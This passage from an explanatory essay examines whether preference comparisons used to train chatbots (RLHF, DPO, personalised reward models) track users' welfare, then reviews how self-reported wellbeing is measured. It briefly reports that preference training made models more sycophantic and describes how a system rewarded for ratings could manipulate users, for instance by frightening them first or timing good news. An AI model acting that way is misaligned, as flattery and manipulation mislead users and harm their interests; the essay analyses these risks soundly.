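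Halpern and colleagues state that, in general, anonymous comparison rates cannot reliably identify the answer with the highest average welfare, even when there are only two answers, unless the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with how much better it is. Then a loss of 50 would lower the probability fifty times as much as a gain of 1 raises it. But the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. A loss of 5 already brings the tenth user's chance of picking the new answer below 1 per cent, so a loss of 50 can hardly lower it further.

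Recording who made each comparison would help only if the same amount of inconsistency meant the same thing for everyone. If Joan and Peter each prefer the same answer eight times out of ten, but Peter reads every word while Joan skims, the difference between the answers must matter more to Joan, but we can't tell from the comparisons alone who skimmed.

Noise can also vary between pairs of answers. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the corrections as equally important. The win rate reflects how easy the difference is to see. If only a pharmacist could spot the dangerous advice, the win rate might be close to half, and the correction would seem hardly worth making. Whitfill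 and Slocum add that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair, which is not enough to estimate a win rate.

### How much welfare can be lost

A method might miss the best answer and still choose one that is nearly as good. Researchers measure how much welfare a method can lose by its distortion, which is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method achieves in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means people may get only a fifth of the welfare that was possible.

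Gölz and colleagues put each person's value for each answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and use β to measure how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Their worst case can be reproduced with 21 people and β = 10. One person values a special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other twenty value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The special answer has a total value of 1, while any other has 0.2. But when the special answer is compared with another, the one person's nearly certain vote for it balances the twenty slight preferences against it, so each answer in any pair is chosen about 50 per cent of the time. If each person gives only one comparison, a method can only guess which answer is special.

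With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10. The possible loss grows as people choose more reliably, because people who rarely choose the answer they like less reveal less about how much they care.

When β is large and training may change the chatbot without limit, RLHF's distortion can be about twice this minimum. In practice, developers penalise large changes from the chatbot's original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that with this restriction, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The fitted scores are most accurate for the pairs that people compared most often, but the restricted chatbot may have to choose between answers that people rarely compared. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture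 of answers that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time. It achieves the minimum distortion with or without the restriction.

These figures are worst cases, not estimates of how much current chatbots lose. Distortion can also understate suffering, because it compares averages. If the ten users from the earlier example are placed on a scale from 0 to 1, with the tenth user's loss at 0 and the others' gain at 1, the neutral answer is worth 0.98 to everyone and the harmful one averages 0.9. A system that chose the harmful answer would have a ratio of only 1.09, even though one user would be at the very bottom of the scale.

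### Where comparisons work well

Comparisons work best when people want the same thing and can see at once which answer provides it. If Joan asks how many 200-milligram tablets make 600 milligrams, every competent rater will prefer "three" to "six". When everyone is better off with the same answer, that answer also has the higher average welfare, even if some people feel more strongly about it than others. Halpern and colleagues report that these training methods have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree. They also note that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it, which is a good reason to ask for comparisons.

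However, a reward model can rank an answer below one that everybody likes less. The review describes a proof of this by Luise Ge and colleagues for models that compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features. The error can occur because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons.

Answers to many questions about how to live are also hard to judge right away. Someone comparing two answers about whether to leave her job cannot yet know which would make her life go better, and she may pick the more flattering one.

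Even if people agree on the better answer in every pair, we can't tell from their choices which improvements matter most. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one chatbot corrects a critical medical error and another does better on two minor points. The second wins two comparisons out of three, but the first is far more useful. The importance of each improvement matters because training can improve some answers at the expense of others. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the fit worsened on 27 per cent of them even though it improved overall.

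### Collecting or keeping more information

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which uses ordinary comparisons but gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. One version fits a mean and a spread, and another assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer. For caution, a system can then rank answers by the low end of the range, which lowers the rank of an answer with a small chance of being very bad.

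They tested this on data from the AI company Anthropic, which had asked raters which answer was more helpful in one set of comparisons and which was less harmful in another. The reward model had no information about which question the raters had answered. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. The version with evenly spaced scores made this mistake 13 per cent of the time when it ranked answers by the lowest hundredth of the range. It judged helpfulness with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model.

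The method can reveal that people disagree, but it doesn't directly measure how much anyone stands to lose. Suppose we know that the neutral answer is worth 0 to all ten users, and we fit a bell curve to the new answer's 90 per cent win rate. The curve's mean is then 1.28 standard deviations above zero, and its first percentile is about one standard deviation below zero. A cautious system would therefore reject the new answer and protect the tenth user. But it would also reject the answer if the tenth user lost only half a unit, even though the answer would then raise average welfare.

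Numerical ratings can supply the missing information about how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people report how much an answer is worth to them, ordinary least-squares regression recovers the average even without information about who gave each report. Ratings of +1 from nine users and −50 from the tenth would give the correct average of −4.1. On a scale from −5 to +5, however, the tenth user could rate the answer no lower than −5, and the average would be +0.4. The method also assumes that a given number means the same amount of welfare for everyone.

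Developers could also record which comparisons came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, given certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, but one is not. They add that the time a person takes to choose may indicate how strongly the person feels.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They then train a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores matches that amount. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers and reported that it took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing. In one test, raters also chose between two chatbots that differed on only three questions. Training on the amounts favoured the chatbot the rater preferred in 90 per cent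 of cases, compared with 83 per cent for DPO, which uses only the choices. In a larger test, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often. The payment method did better when cases were weighted by the amount offered (57 against 53 per cent), but worse on matters of style.

The raters stated amounts but did not have to pay them. Whitfill and Slocum also aim to serve only the developer's preferences, and assume that each extra dollar is worth the same. Using payments to add up the welfare of different users is harder to defend, because a dollar usually matters more to someone who has less money. Suppose nine well-off students would each pay $5 for an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, and a tenth, who needs the grant, can spare only $30 to have it included. The total is $45 for leaving it out and $30 for including it, so the answer without the grant would be chosen.

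Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by how much those amounts typically vary. This would reduce the influence of wealth, but it would also remove real differences in need. For example, a student whose questions were all about whether she could afford college would count no more than one who only wanted better prose.

A different response is to limit what a system may do to any one person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), by Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, argues that RLHF offers poor guarantees when people disagree, and that it is still unclear what should replace it. One family of methods in the paper maximises total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any individual or group. If no user could lose more than 10 units, the answer that lowers the tenth user's welfare by 50 would be unacceptable even if a thousand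 others each gained 1. To apply such a limit, a developer would need to estimate what each person or group stands to lose, which cannot be done from pooled anonymous comparisons.

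## Can a model be fitted to one individual?

If developers record who made each comparison, they can try to learn what each person cares about instead of fitting one set of scores to everybody. A personalised reward model gives the same answer different scores for different users, so advice about the light dose could rank highest for Peter and advice about the strong dose could rank highest for Joan. But hardly anyone makes enough comparisons to train a reward model on their data alone, so developers train most of the model on everyone's data and fit only a small part to each user.

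### A hidden variable for each user

One design is variational preference learning, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024. It uses two neural networks. The encoder reads a few of a user's comparisons and condenses them into a short list of numbers, z. Because a few comparisons leave a lot uncertain, it estimates a mean and a spread for each number. The decoder then scores an answer using the question, the answer and z, so two users with different z can have different scores for the same text. Nobody decides beforehand what the numbers in z stand for. Training adjusts both networks to make this quantity as large as possible:

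average log-probability of the user's choices, given z − c × D

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probabilities. D measures how far the estimate of z has moved from a bell curve shared by all users, and c sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Because of this penalty, the encoder moves its estimate for Peter away from the shared curve only if that makes his choices noticeably easier to predict.

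Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty for using z can also cause the method to fail. The decoder can already predict most choices from the full text of the question and answer, while z is a noisy summary that incurs a penalty when used. Training may therefore end with a decoder that ignores z and gives any answer the same reward for everyone.

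Kim and Kim detected this by reversing all of a user's choices to create an imaginary person with the opposite tastes. On a toy dataset about pets, a system built on a small language model gave this imaginary person a z whose mean had roughly the opposite sign to the user's. A system built on a larger language model gave the user and the imaginary person almost the same z. If Joan and Peter's assistant had this problem, it would keep a separate record for each of them but still give them the same advice. Kim and Kim reduced the problem by training the encoder to produce mirror-image results for reversed choices, and reported better predictions.

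### Shared components with personal weights

The other main design treats a user's reward as a weighted sum of components that all users share:

r_u = w_u · V

V lists an answer's score on each component, and w_u lists how much each component matters to user u. Suppose the components are pain relief and a clear head. The strong dose scores 8 for relief and 2 for clarity, while the light dose scores 4 and 9. If Joan's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the strong dose is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 to her and the light dose 4.5. If Peter's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the strong dose is worth 3.2 to him and the light dose 8.0.

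Real components have no such labels, because training finds the components and the weights together from people's choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives conciseness, formality and empathy as examples of what a component might capture. For a new user, developers keep the components fixed and learn only the weights, which may be just two or eight numbers. This leaves little to learn for each user, but if Peter cares about something that none of the components captures, no choice of weights can represent it.

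Two recent methods aim to make better use of scarce data. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to adapt quickly. They fit the weights to a small part of each user's data, test them on the rest, and adjust the shared starting point to improve the next fit. They also give extra influence to users whom the model predicts badly. Lee and colleagues estimate a range for each user's tastes. The range is wide if the user has made few or inconsistent comparisons, and uncertain estimates have less influence on training.

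### How much personalisation improves prediction

Researchers have tested both methods on two collections of human judgements. PRISM, collected in 2023, contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries who talked with 21 language models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants rated up to four answers to their opening message and two more at each later turn. They gave 68,371 ratings, about 45 per person. Cai and colleagues used data from 1,287 of these people, who averaged six dialogues each. They kept half of each person's data for testing, which left about three dialogues for learning that person's tastes.

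The other collection contains choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. It covers only 40 annotators, but each made about 3,750 comparisons. Cai and colleagues fitted their models to 50 to 150 comparisons per annotator to imitate a realistic shortage of data.

They measured how often a model gave the higher score to the answer the person had preferred. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The Reddit column shows results with up to 100 comparisons per person.

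| Model | PRISM, % correct | Reddit, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| Hidden variable (variational preference learning) | 64.3 | 67.6 |
| Weighted components (an earlier method, LoRe) | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| Weighted components with quick adaptation | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| The same, on a newer pretrained reward model | 65.3 | 69.6 |

The best personalised model beats the shared one by 0.9 points on PRISM and 1.8 on Reddit. Some of this gain probably comes from the newer pretrained model, since it falls to 0.5 and 1.0 points without it. Several other personalised methods did no better than the shared model on PRISM. Lee and colleagues, who started from a much smaller language model, report a rise from 60.1 to 61.8 per cent on PRISM, and from 60.9 to 62.9 per cent on Reddit with 150 comparisons per person. Their gain was larger, from 90.4 to 95.3 per cent, on a synthetic benchmark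 designed to have very diverse preferences.

The models also serve some people much worse than their average accuracy suggests. For the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst, Cai and colleagues' model was right about 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of this must be bad luck, because each person's result depends on only a few dialogues, and people with unlucky results end up in the bottom tenth. But a user in that group would have little reason to trust the model's predictions of what they want.

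Larger models don't reliably solve the problem. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well reward models handle individual preferences, the strongest model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76 per cent in all three subject areas. In one family of reward models, the largest did better than the smallest in two areas and worse in the third.

### What six answers can tell

Some of the difficulty is that a few answers can distinguish only a limited number of types of person. Suppose Peter answers six questions, each with two possible replies. His answers can form 2⁶ = 64 patterns, so a model that knows nothing else about him can distinguish at most 64 types. This might be enough if people came in a few types. But if five areas of life can each have low, medium or high importance, there are 3⁵ = 243 types. Telling them apart would take at least eight perfectly chosen questions.

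The limit of 64 also assumes that people never make mistakes. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8 per cent of the time. Suppose Peter's choices match his settled preferences three times out of four. Each comparison then carries about a fifth as much information as a perfectly reliable one. Six such comparisons provide little more information than one reliable yes-or-no answer, which can separate only two types.

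PRISM participants gave more information than this, because four answers can be ranked in 24 ways and each person gave about 45 ratings. But they chose their own topics, so if someone asked only about politics and cooking, a model could learn little about how she weighs pain relief against a clear head, however many answers she rated.

### When differences between users help

Other people's answers can make up for some of this shortage, provided those people differ in the right ways. The two doses show why. Suppose a system knows Joan's and Peter's weights and how much the strong dose is worth to each, but doesn't know how the dose scores for relief and clarity. It then has two equations:

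0.9 × relief + 0.1 × clarity = 7.4

0.2 × relief + 0.8 × clarity = 3.2

The only solution is 8 for relief and 2 for clarity. If Peter had the same weights as Joan, the second equation would repeat the first. A relief score of 7 and a clarity score of 11 would then fit equally well, and the system might recommend the strong dose to a new user who badly needed a clear head.

A real system has a harder task, because it must also estimate the weights and has only users' choices to learn from, not exact values. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) shows when it can still learn efficiently. The users' weights must together cover every direction in which a mistake about the components could change which answer is best. This is guaranteed if there are at least as many independent patterns of weights as components.

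Kang measures a system's loss by how much worse its top-ranked answer is than the user's real favourite. If the diversity condition holds, a simple learner that acts on its current best estimate has a limited total loss, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the worst-case total loss of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Diversity also lets a system that learns from stored comparisons cut its expected loss to a tenth with only a fixed number of extra comparisons.

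These results assume that people's rewards are weighted sums of shared components, and that each user has one best answer by a clear margin. Kang tested them only in simulations. The main simulation had ten users and ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 per user, with most of the mistakes near the start. The theory therefore doesn't show that 45 ratings per person are enough. Kang acknowledges that the practical evidence is mixed, since some studies find that shared models match or beat personalised ones.

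For welfare, the condition gives developers a reason to care who their raters are. If all the raters were healthy, a system would probably never learn to distinguish pain that people can work through from pain they can't, because none of the raters' choices would depend on the difference.

### Asking people what matters to them

Medical researchers were already fitting weighted sums to individuals in the early 1990s, when Ciaran O'Boyle, Hannah McGee and colleagues in Dublin developed an interview called the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, or SEIQoL. Patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them and rate how each is going. They then give overall ratings to about thirty hypothetical lives with different levels of success in those areas. A regression on these overall ratings estimates how much weight the patient gives each area.

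Suppose Peter names work, marriage, physical comfort, friends and money, and rates them 80, 70, 30, 60 and 60 out of 100. If his judgements of the hypothetical lives imply weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, his score is 64. The formula is the same as in the personalised reward model, but Peter has chosen the components himself and we know what they mean. He also judges how good a life would be, which is much closer to welfare than choosing between two replies.

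In *Individual quality of life in patients undergoing hip replacement* (1992), O'Boyle and colleagues found that patients' scores rose after the operation. Patients named health, but also things such as family and leisure, which a standard health questionnaire might have missed. Interviewers present some of the hypothetical lives twice to check whether a patient judges them consistently. Judgements are usually fairly consistent within an interview, and weights are broadly similar a week or two later. Over longer periods, patients may name different areas altogether.

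It is less clear that the weights improve the score. In *Individual Importance Weighting of Domain Satisfaction Ratings does Not Increase Validity* (2018), Julia Rohrer and Stefan Schmukle found that people's satisfaction with different areas of life does not predict their overall life satisfaction any better when each area is weighted by its importance to them. One possible reason is that a person's satisfaction with an area already reflects how much it matters to them. Another is that weights often make little difference to a total. For example, with equal weights, Peter's score would be 60 instead of 64.

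This finding counts against using personal weights to measure how well someone's life is going, but it is weaker evidence against using them to make decisions. With equal weights, the strong dose would score 5 and the light dose 6.5, so an assistant would recommend the light dose to both Joan and Peter. That would be a mistake for Joan, because the strong dose gives more relief at the expense of clarity, and she cares far more about relief. Rohrer and Schmukle's result also concerns the importance people state, whereas SEIQoL infers its weights from people's judgements about whole lives.

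People seem to prefer being asked what they want to having it inferred. Participants in a study by Kirk and colleagues rated the acceptability of six ways to personalise a chatbot. Methods that use explicit judgements or stated preferences averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or physiological responses.

### Whether people notice the difference, and whether it helps them

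Kirk and colleagues also tested whether people prefer models trained on their own ratings. Two years after the PRISM data collection, 530 of the original participants returned to talk with four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. A third was also trained on these ratings but used a short learned code for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant, based on either their demographics or a summary of their preferences.

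On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points above the ordinary one and the pooled model 4.3 points above it, so individual tuning added about 1.5 points to the gain from training on other people's ratings. The model with a written description scored 3.6 points below the ordinary one, largely because its answers were shorter. Kirk and colleagues caution that larger models may use such descriptions better.

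The advantage may be small because people mostly like the same things in an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people with different tastes also ask about different things. A model trained on everyone's ratings may therefore learn which style suits each kind of question, and so suit the person asking.

A more serious problem is that neither dataset records whether anyone's life went better. PRISM records which reply a person liked, and the Reddit data record which summary an annotator preferred. A model could correctly predict every one of Joan's ratings, including which advice she would approve of on first reading, and still be wrong about which advice would help her sleep. Even when Kirk and colleagues asked participants to discuss their emotional wellbeing, the study measured how participants rated the conversation and how engaging they found it, not how they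 felt in the following weeks.

One reason to take this gap seriously is that training on preferences made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to present themselves as a friend, as well as more specific. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Unwarranted agreement is unlikely to help someone, though more specific advice may well do so.

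*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed people for longer. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of the earlier conversations, or one with a profile based on a detailed survey. They asked participants how close they felt to the chatbot, how useful they found it, how willing they were to follow its advice, and how comfortable they were asking other people for advice. They also counted personal disclosures in the conversations.

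Participants could tell when a chatbot was personalised, but they didn't find it more useful or feel closer to it. In all three groups, participants found the chatbot more useful and competent, and felt closer to it, as the days passed. Because every group used a chatbot, the study can't show how much of this came from talking to one and how much from taking part in a five-day study.

The differences between groups were small and didn't all favour personalisation. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the advice. The chatbot with a memory had nothing stored yet, so its instructions to personalise may have been responsible. The memory group's personal disclosures later increased faster than the control group's, although people in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. People in the control and memory groups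 became less comfortable asking other humans for advice, while those whose chatbot had the survey profile remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before.

The main results don't include whether participants' relationships improved or whether they felt better. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial, also led by Kirk, that did measure social and emotional health. In that trial, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had no effect on those outcomes, but made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

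## What do people's reports of their own wellbeing measure?

The obvious way to find out whether Joan is sleeping better or hurting less is to ask her. Predicting which reply she will like does not show this. Psychologists, economists and doctors have asked people such questions for decades, but they ask in different ways, and whose life seems to be going better can depend on how they ask.

### Four ways of asking

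One of the most common questions about life as a whole is the Cantril Ladder. As *Predictors of subjective well-being in Korean men and women* describes it, people imagine a ladder with rungs numbered from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible life, and say which rung they are on. The Gallup World Poll asks people in more than 140 countries this question every year. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) analysed the words 1,581 British adults used in response to the ladder, and found that it made them think about power and wealth. The wording therefore matters even among questions about a whole life. In *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) compared the ladder with a question about life satisfaction, and found that answers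 to the satisfaction question correlated more strongly with flourishing.

Experience sampling records feelings as they occur. Joan's phone might prompt her six times a day to say how happy she is right now, so she would not have to remember or sum up anything. But the interruptions are tiresome, and some people stop answering. Daniel Kahneman, Alan Krueger and colleagues designed a less demanding substitute, the day reconstruction method. Joan would go through the previous day episode by episode, writing down what she did and how she felt. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people using the method rate four positive and eight negative feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 6. Their 2004 paper, *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, reports that the answers of 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling.

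Doctors usually ask patients to rate their pain from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). This rating covers one sensation and leaves out what it means to the person. For example, a woman in labour who wants an epidural and another who refuses one might both rate their pain as 8.

Suppose Peter spends a week finishing a difficult contract in moderate pain, while Joan rests comfortably and misses her friends. Joan's answers to the phone prompts might average 7 and Peter's 5, yet Peter might put his life on the eighth rung and Joan hers on the fifth. Both could be answering accurately, because the prompts are about how the hours felt and the ladder is about how life compares with what it could be. A hedonist would rely on the prompts, while someone who thinks wellbeing is getting what one wants would probably prefer the ladder.

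The two kinds of answer also disagree in real data. In 2010, Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' ladder ratings kept rising with income, but their everyday feelings stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later prompted people by phone and found that feelings kept improving above that level. When he and Kahneman reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers in 2023, they found the levelling-off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. The disagreement was therefore smaller than it first seemed, and came partly from how researchers had asked about feelings.

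### Pain as it happens and pain as people remember it

Someone who rates an experience afterwards has to remember it and combine many moments into one judgement. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) argue that people should judge an experience as worse when moments of misery are added to it, but people often don't. For example, they should judge a course of nine painful injections to be worse than a course of seven.

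In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students had the long trial first. Throughout both trials, students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Average discomfort after 60 seconds was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 points over the last 30 seconds of the long trial.

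The researchers had told the students to expect three trials, and after the second they let the students choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though it included all the pain of the short one and more. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had fallen by two points or more at the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. Most students knew that the long trial lasted longer, but they remembered it as less uncomfortable overall.

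Earlier work by Carol Varey and Kahneman suggests why. They showed people series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else every five minutes, and asked how bad each episode was as a whole. The worst and last ratings together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, and the length of the episode accounted for only 3 per cent more. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8.

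The table gives three scores each for these two episodes and two invented episodes. "Peak and end" is the average of the worst rating and the last rating.

| Discomfort every five minutes | Peak and end | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 6 | 4.75 | 19 |
| 6, once | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5, twelve times | 5 | 5 | 60 |

Suppose an assistant that plans Joan's dental treatment was trained on ratings patients gave afterwards. If those ratings follow the worst and last moments, the assistant will choose an hour of discomfort at level 5 over five minutes at level 6, even though the hour involves ten times as much discomfort in total. A useless, mildly painful stretch at the end of an appointment will also improve the rating, so the training will reward adding one. To avoid these mistakes, the assistant would have to add up the discomfort, or average it over a fixed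 period that includes the painless time after a shorter treatment. Averaging ratings made during the treatment alone would not work, because the extra stretch lowers that average too.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested whether a less painful ending changes how patients remember a procedure. It studied 682 outpatients who had a camera passed through the bowel. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three extra minutes, which hurt less than the earlier stages. Patients did not know which group they were in, and rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute by moving a marker on a screen. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 in the group with the extra time and 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards, the first group rated the total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10 and the second at 4.9.

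The trial also shows that remembered discomfort reflects more than the worst and last moments. It correlated most strongly with average pain over the whole procedure (0.56), then with the worst pain (0.44) and the final pain (0.33), and only weakly with the length of the procedure (0.10). *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from many kinds of experience. The peak and end predicted people's later judgements well, but the overall average did about equally well, and duration had essentially no effect. It is therefore uncertain which moments people weigh most, but fairly clear that they give little weight to how long an experience lasted.

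A person might still have good reason to care about the memory. Someone who remembers a colonoscopy as bearable may come back for the next one, which could catch a cancer early. Redelmeier and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the patients with the gentler ending returned within about five years, against 48 per cent of the others. That gap could be due to chance, although it became statistically significant after they adjusted for patients' medical histories and findings. The students had no such reason to choose the long trial. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake, and doubt that any of the students would have preferred to stay in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

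### Happiness and expectation

Asking Joan how she feels now avoids errors of memory, but her answer may depend on what she was expecting. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) gave 26 people £20 each and had them make 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to show how happy they were. By the end they had £28.51 on average, but they were no happier than at the start.

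The equation that best explained the ratings was:

Happiness(t) = w0 + w1 Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w2 Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w3 Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

Here t is the current trial, and each sum covers every trial j up to t. CR (certain reward) is the amount the person received by choosing the safe option. EV (expected value) is the average payoff of a gamble the person chose, and RPE (reward prediction error) is the actual outcome minus that average. EV and RPE are zero for trials where the person took the safe option, and CR is zero for trials where they gambled. The constant w0 is the person's baseline, and the other weights show how strongly each kind of event affects them. The forgetting factor γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so an event five trials ago had about 8 per cent of the effect of one that had just happened.

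Suppose w2 is 4 points of happiness per pound and w3 is 8. If Peter bets on an even chance of £2 or nothing, his expected value is £1. If he gets nothing, the effect is 4 × 1 + 8 × (−1) = −4. If the gamble was instead between nothing and losing £2, his expected value was −£1, and getting nothing has an effect of 4 × (−1) + 8 × 1 = +4. The outcome is the same in both cases, but he is less happy in one and happier in the other. Rearranging the terms for a gamble shows why:

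effect = w3 × outcome − (w3 − w2) × EV

In all the experiments, w3 was larger than w2 on average, so a given outcome made people happier when they had expected less. But positive expectations made people a little happier before the outcome arrived, and people were happier after choosing a good gamble even when they never learned the result.

The model has held up reasonably well. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones without pay, and FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists a later preregistered study that mostly confirmed it. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* again found, in four datasets, that surprises had more effect than expectations. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated the size of a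 prize from the chance of winning it. Happiness depended on how surprising a win was, which helped people learn about the game, rather than on how the amount compared with what they had predicted. All these studies concern small bets over a short time, and in the original experiment the model explained a little under half of the variation in the average person's ratings.

A system rewarded for high ratings could exploit this. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that announces a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour delay and then tells passengers that the delay will be one hour. If the warning counts as an expected loss of three hours, the invented weights per hour lower a passenger's rating by 12 points. The real delay is two hours better than expected, which adds 16 points and leaves the rating 4 above the baseline. A passenger who hears only about the one-hour delay ends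 up 8 points below the baseline. Both wait an hour, but a system scored only on the final rating would learn to frighten people first. If the rating taken just after the warning also counted, the two policies would score the same with these weights. Rutledge and colleagues note that lowering expectations makes people less happy while they wait, which limits the benefit.

The passengers may be accurately describing a pleasant feeling of relief, but relief is a poor guide to how good the outcome was or whether the airline treated them well. Because of the forgetting factor, an assistant could also get a better answer from Joan by saving its good news until just before it asks her how she is.

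### What does it mean when the score recovers?

If people's expectations catch up with their circumstances, a lasting change should affect their happiness less over time. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation and often compare it to walking on a treadmill without getting anywhere. *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the 'How' and 'Why' of Wellbeing* (Rusk, 2022) describes a simple simulation in which emotions come from errors in the brain's predictions. The simulation reproduced adaptation to changed circumstances.

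Suppose Peter rated his life at 4 soon after his back pain began and at 7 two years later, though the pain is no better. He may really feel better, because he has found ways to work around the pain and no longer dreads each morning. Or he may feel much the same but judge by a new standard. After meeting people with worse backs, he may now use 4 for a state much worse than the one he was in. He may also have changed his mind about what a good life is, and now give more weight to evenings with his wife and less to cycling.

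Researchers who study quality of life in illness call a change of standard, priorities or definition a response shift, an idea Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz set out in 1999. A response shift can produce the same 7 as feeling better, but an assistant should respond to them differently. If Peter feels better, what he has been doing is working. If only his standard has changed, his pain needs as much attention as before. If he has come to value other things, the assistant should help him with those.

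Asking Peter to rate his first months of pain again can help somewhat. If he now rates them at 2 instead of 4, his standard has probably moved, and he has improved by five points on his present scale rather than three. But this method, known as the then-test, depends on memory. Peter may have forgotten how he felt, or he may assume that he must have improved and lower his earlier rating to fit. An interview like SEIQoL, in which patients name the areas of life that matter most to them, can show whether his priorities have changed, but not whether he uses the numbers as he used to.

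The question matters most for people with serious disabilities. In *The disability paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with serious disabilities, 54 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would expect it to be poor.

Many disabled people would say that the outsiders are wrong. Someone who imagines losing the use of their legs thinks about the loss, and forgets that most of a day goes on meals, work, conversation and television. A 2005 study by Jason Riis, George Loewenstein and colleagues supports this. They gave handheld computers to 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people, and prompted them to report their moods over a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, but healthy people predicted that life on dialysis would feel much worse. The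 participants reported their moods as they went along, so the result can't be explained by patients remembering their moods as better than they were.

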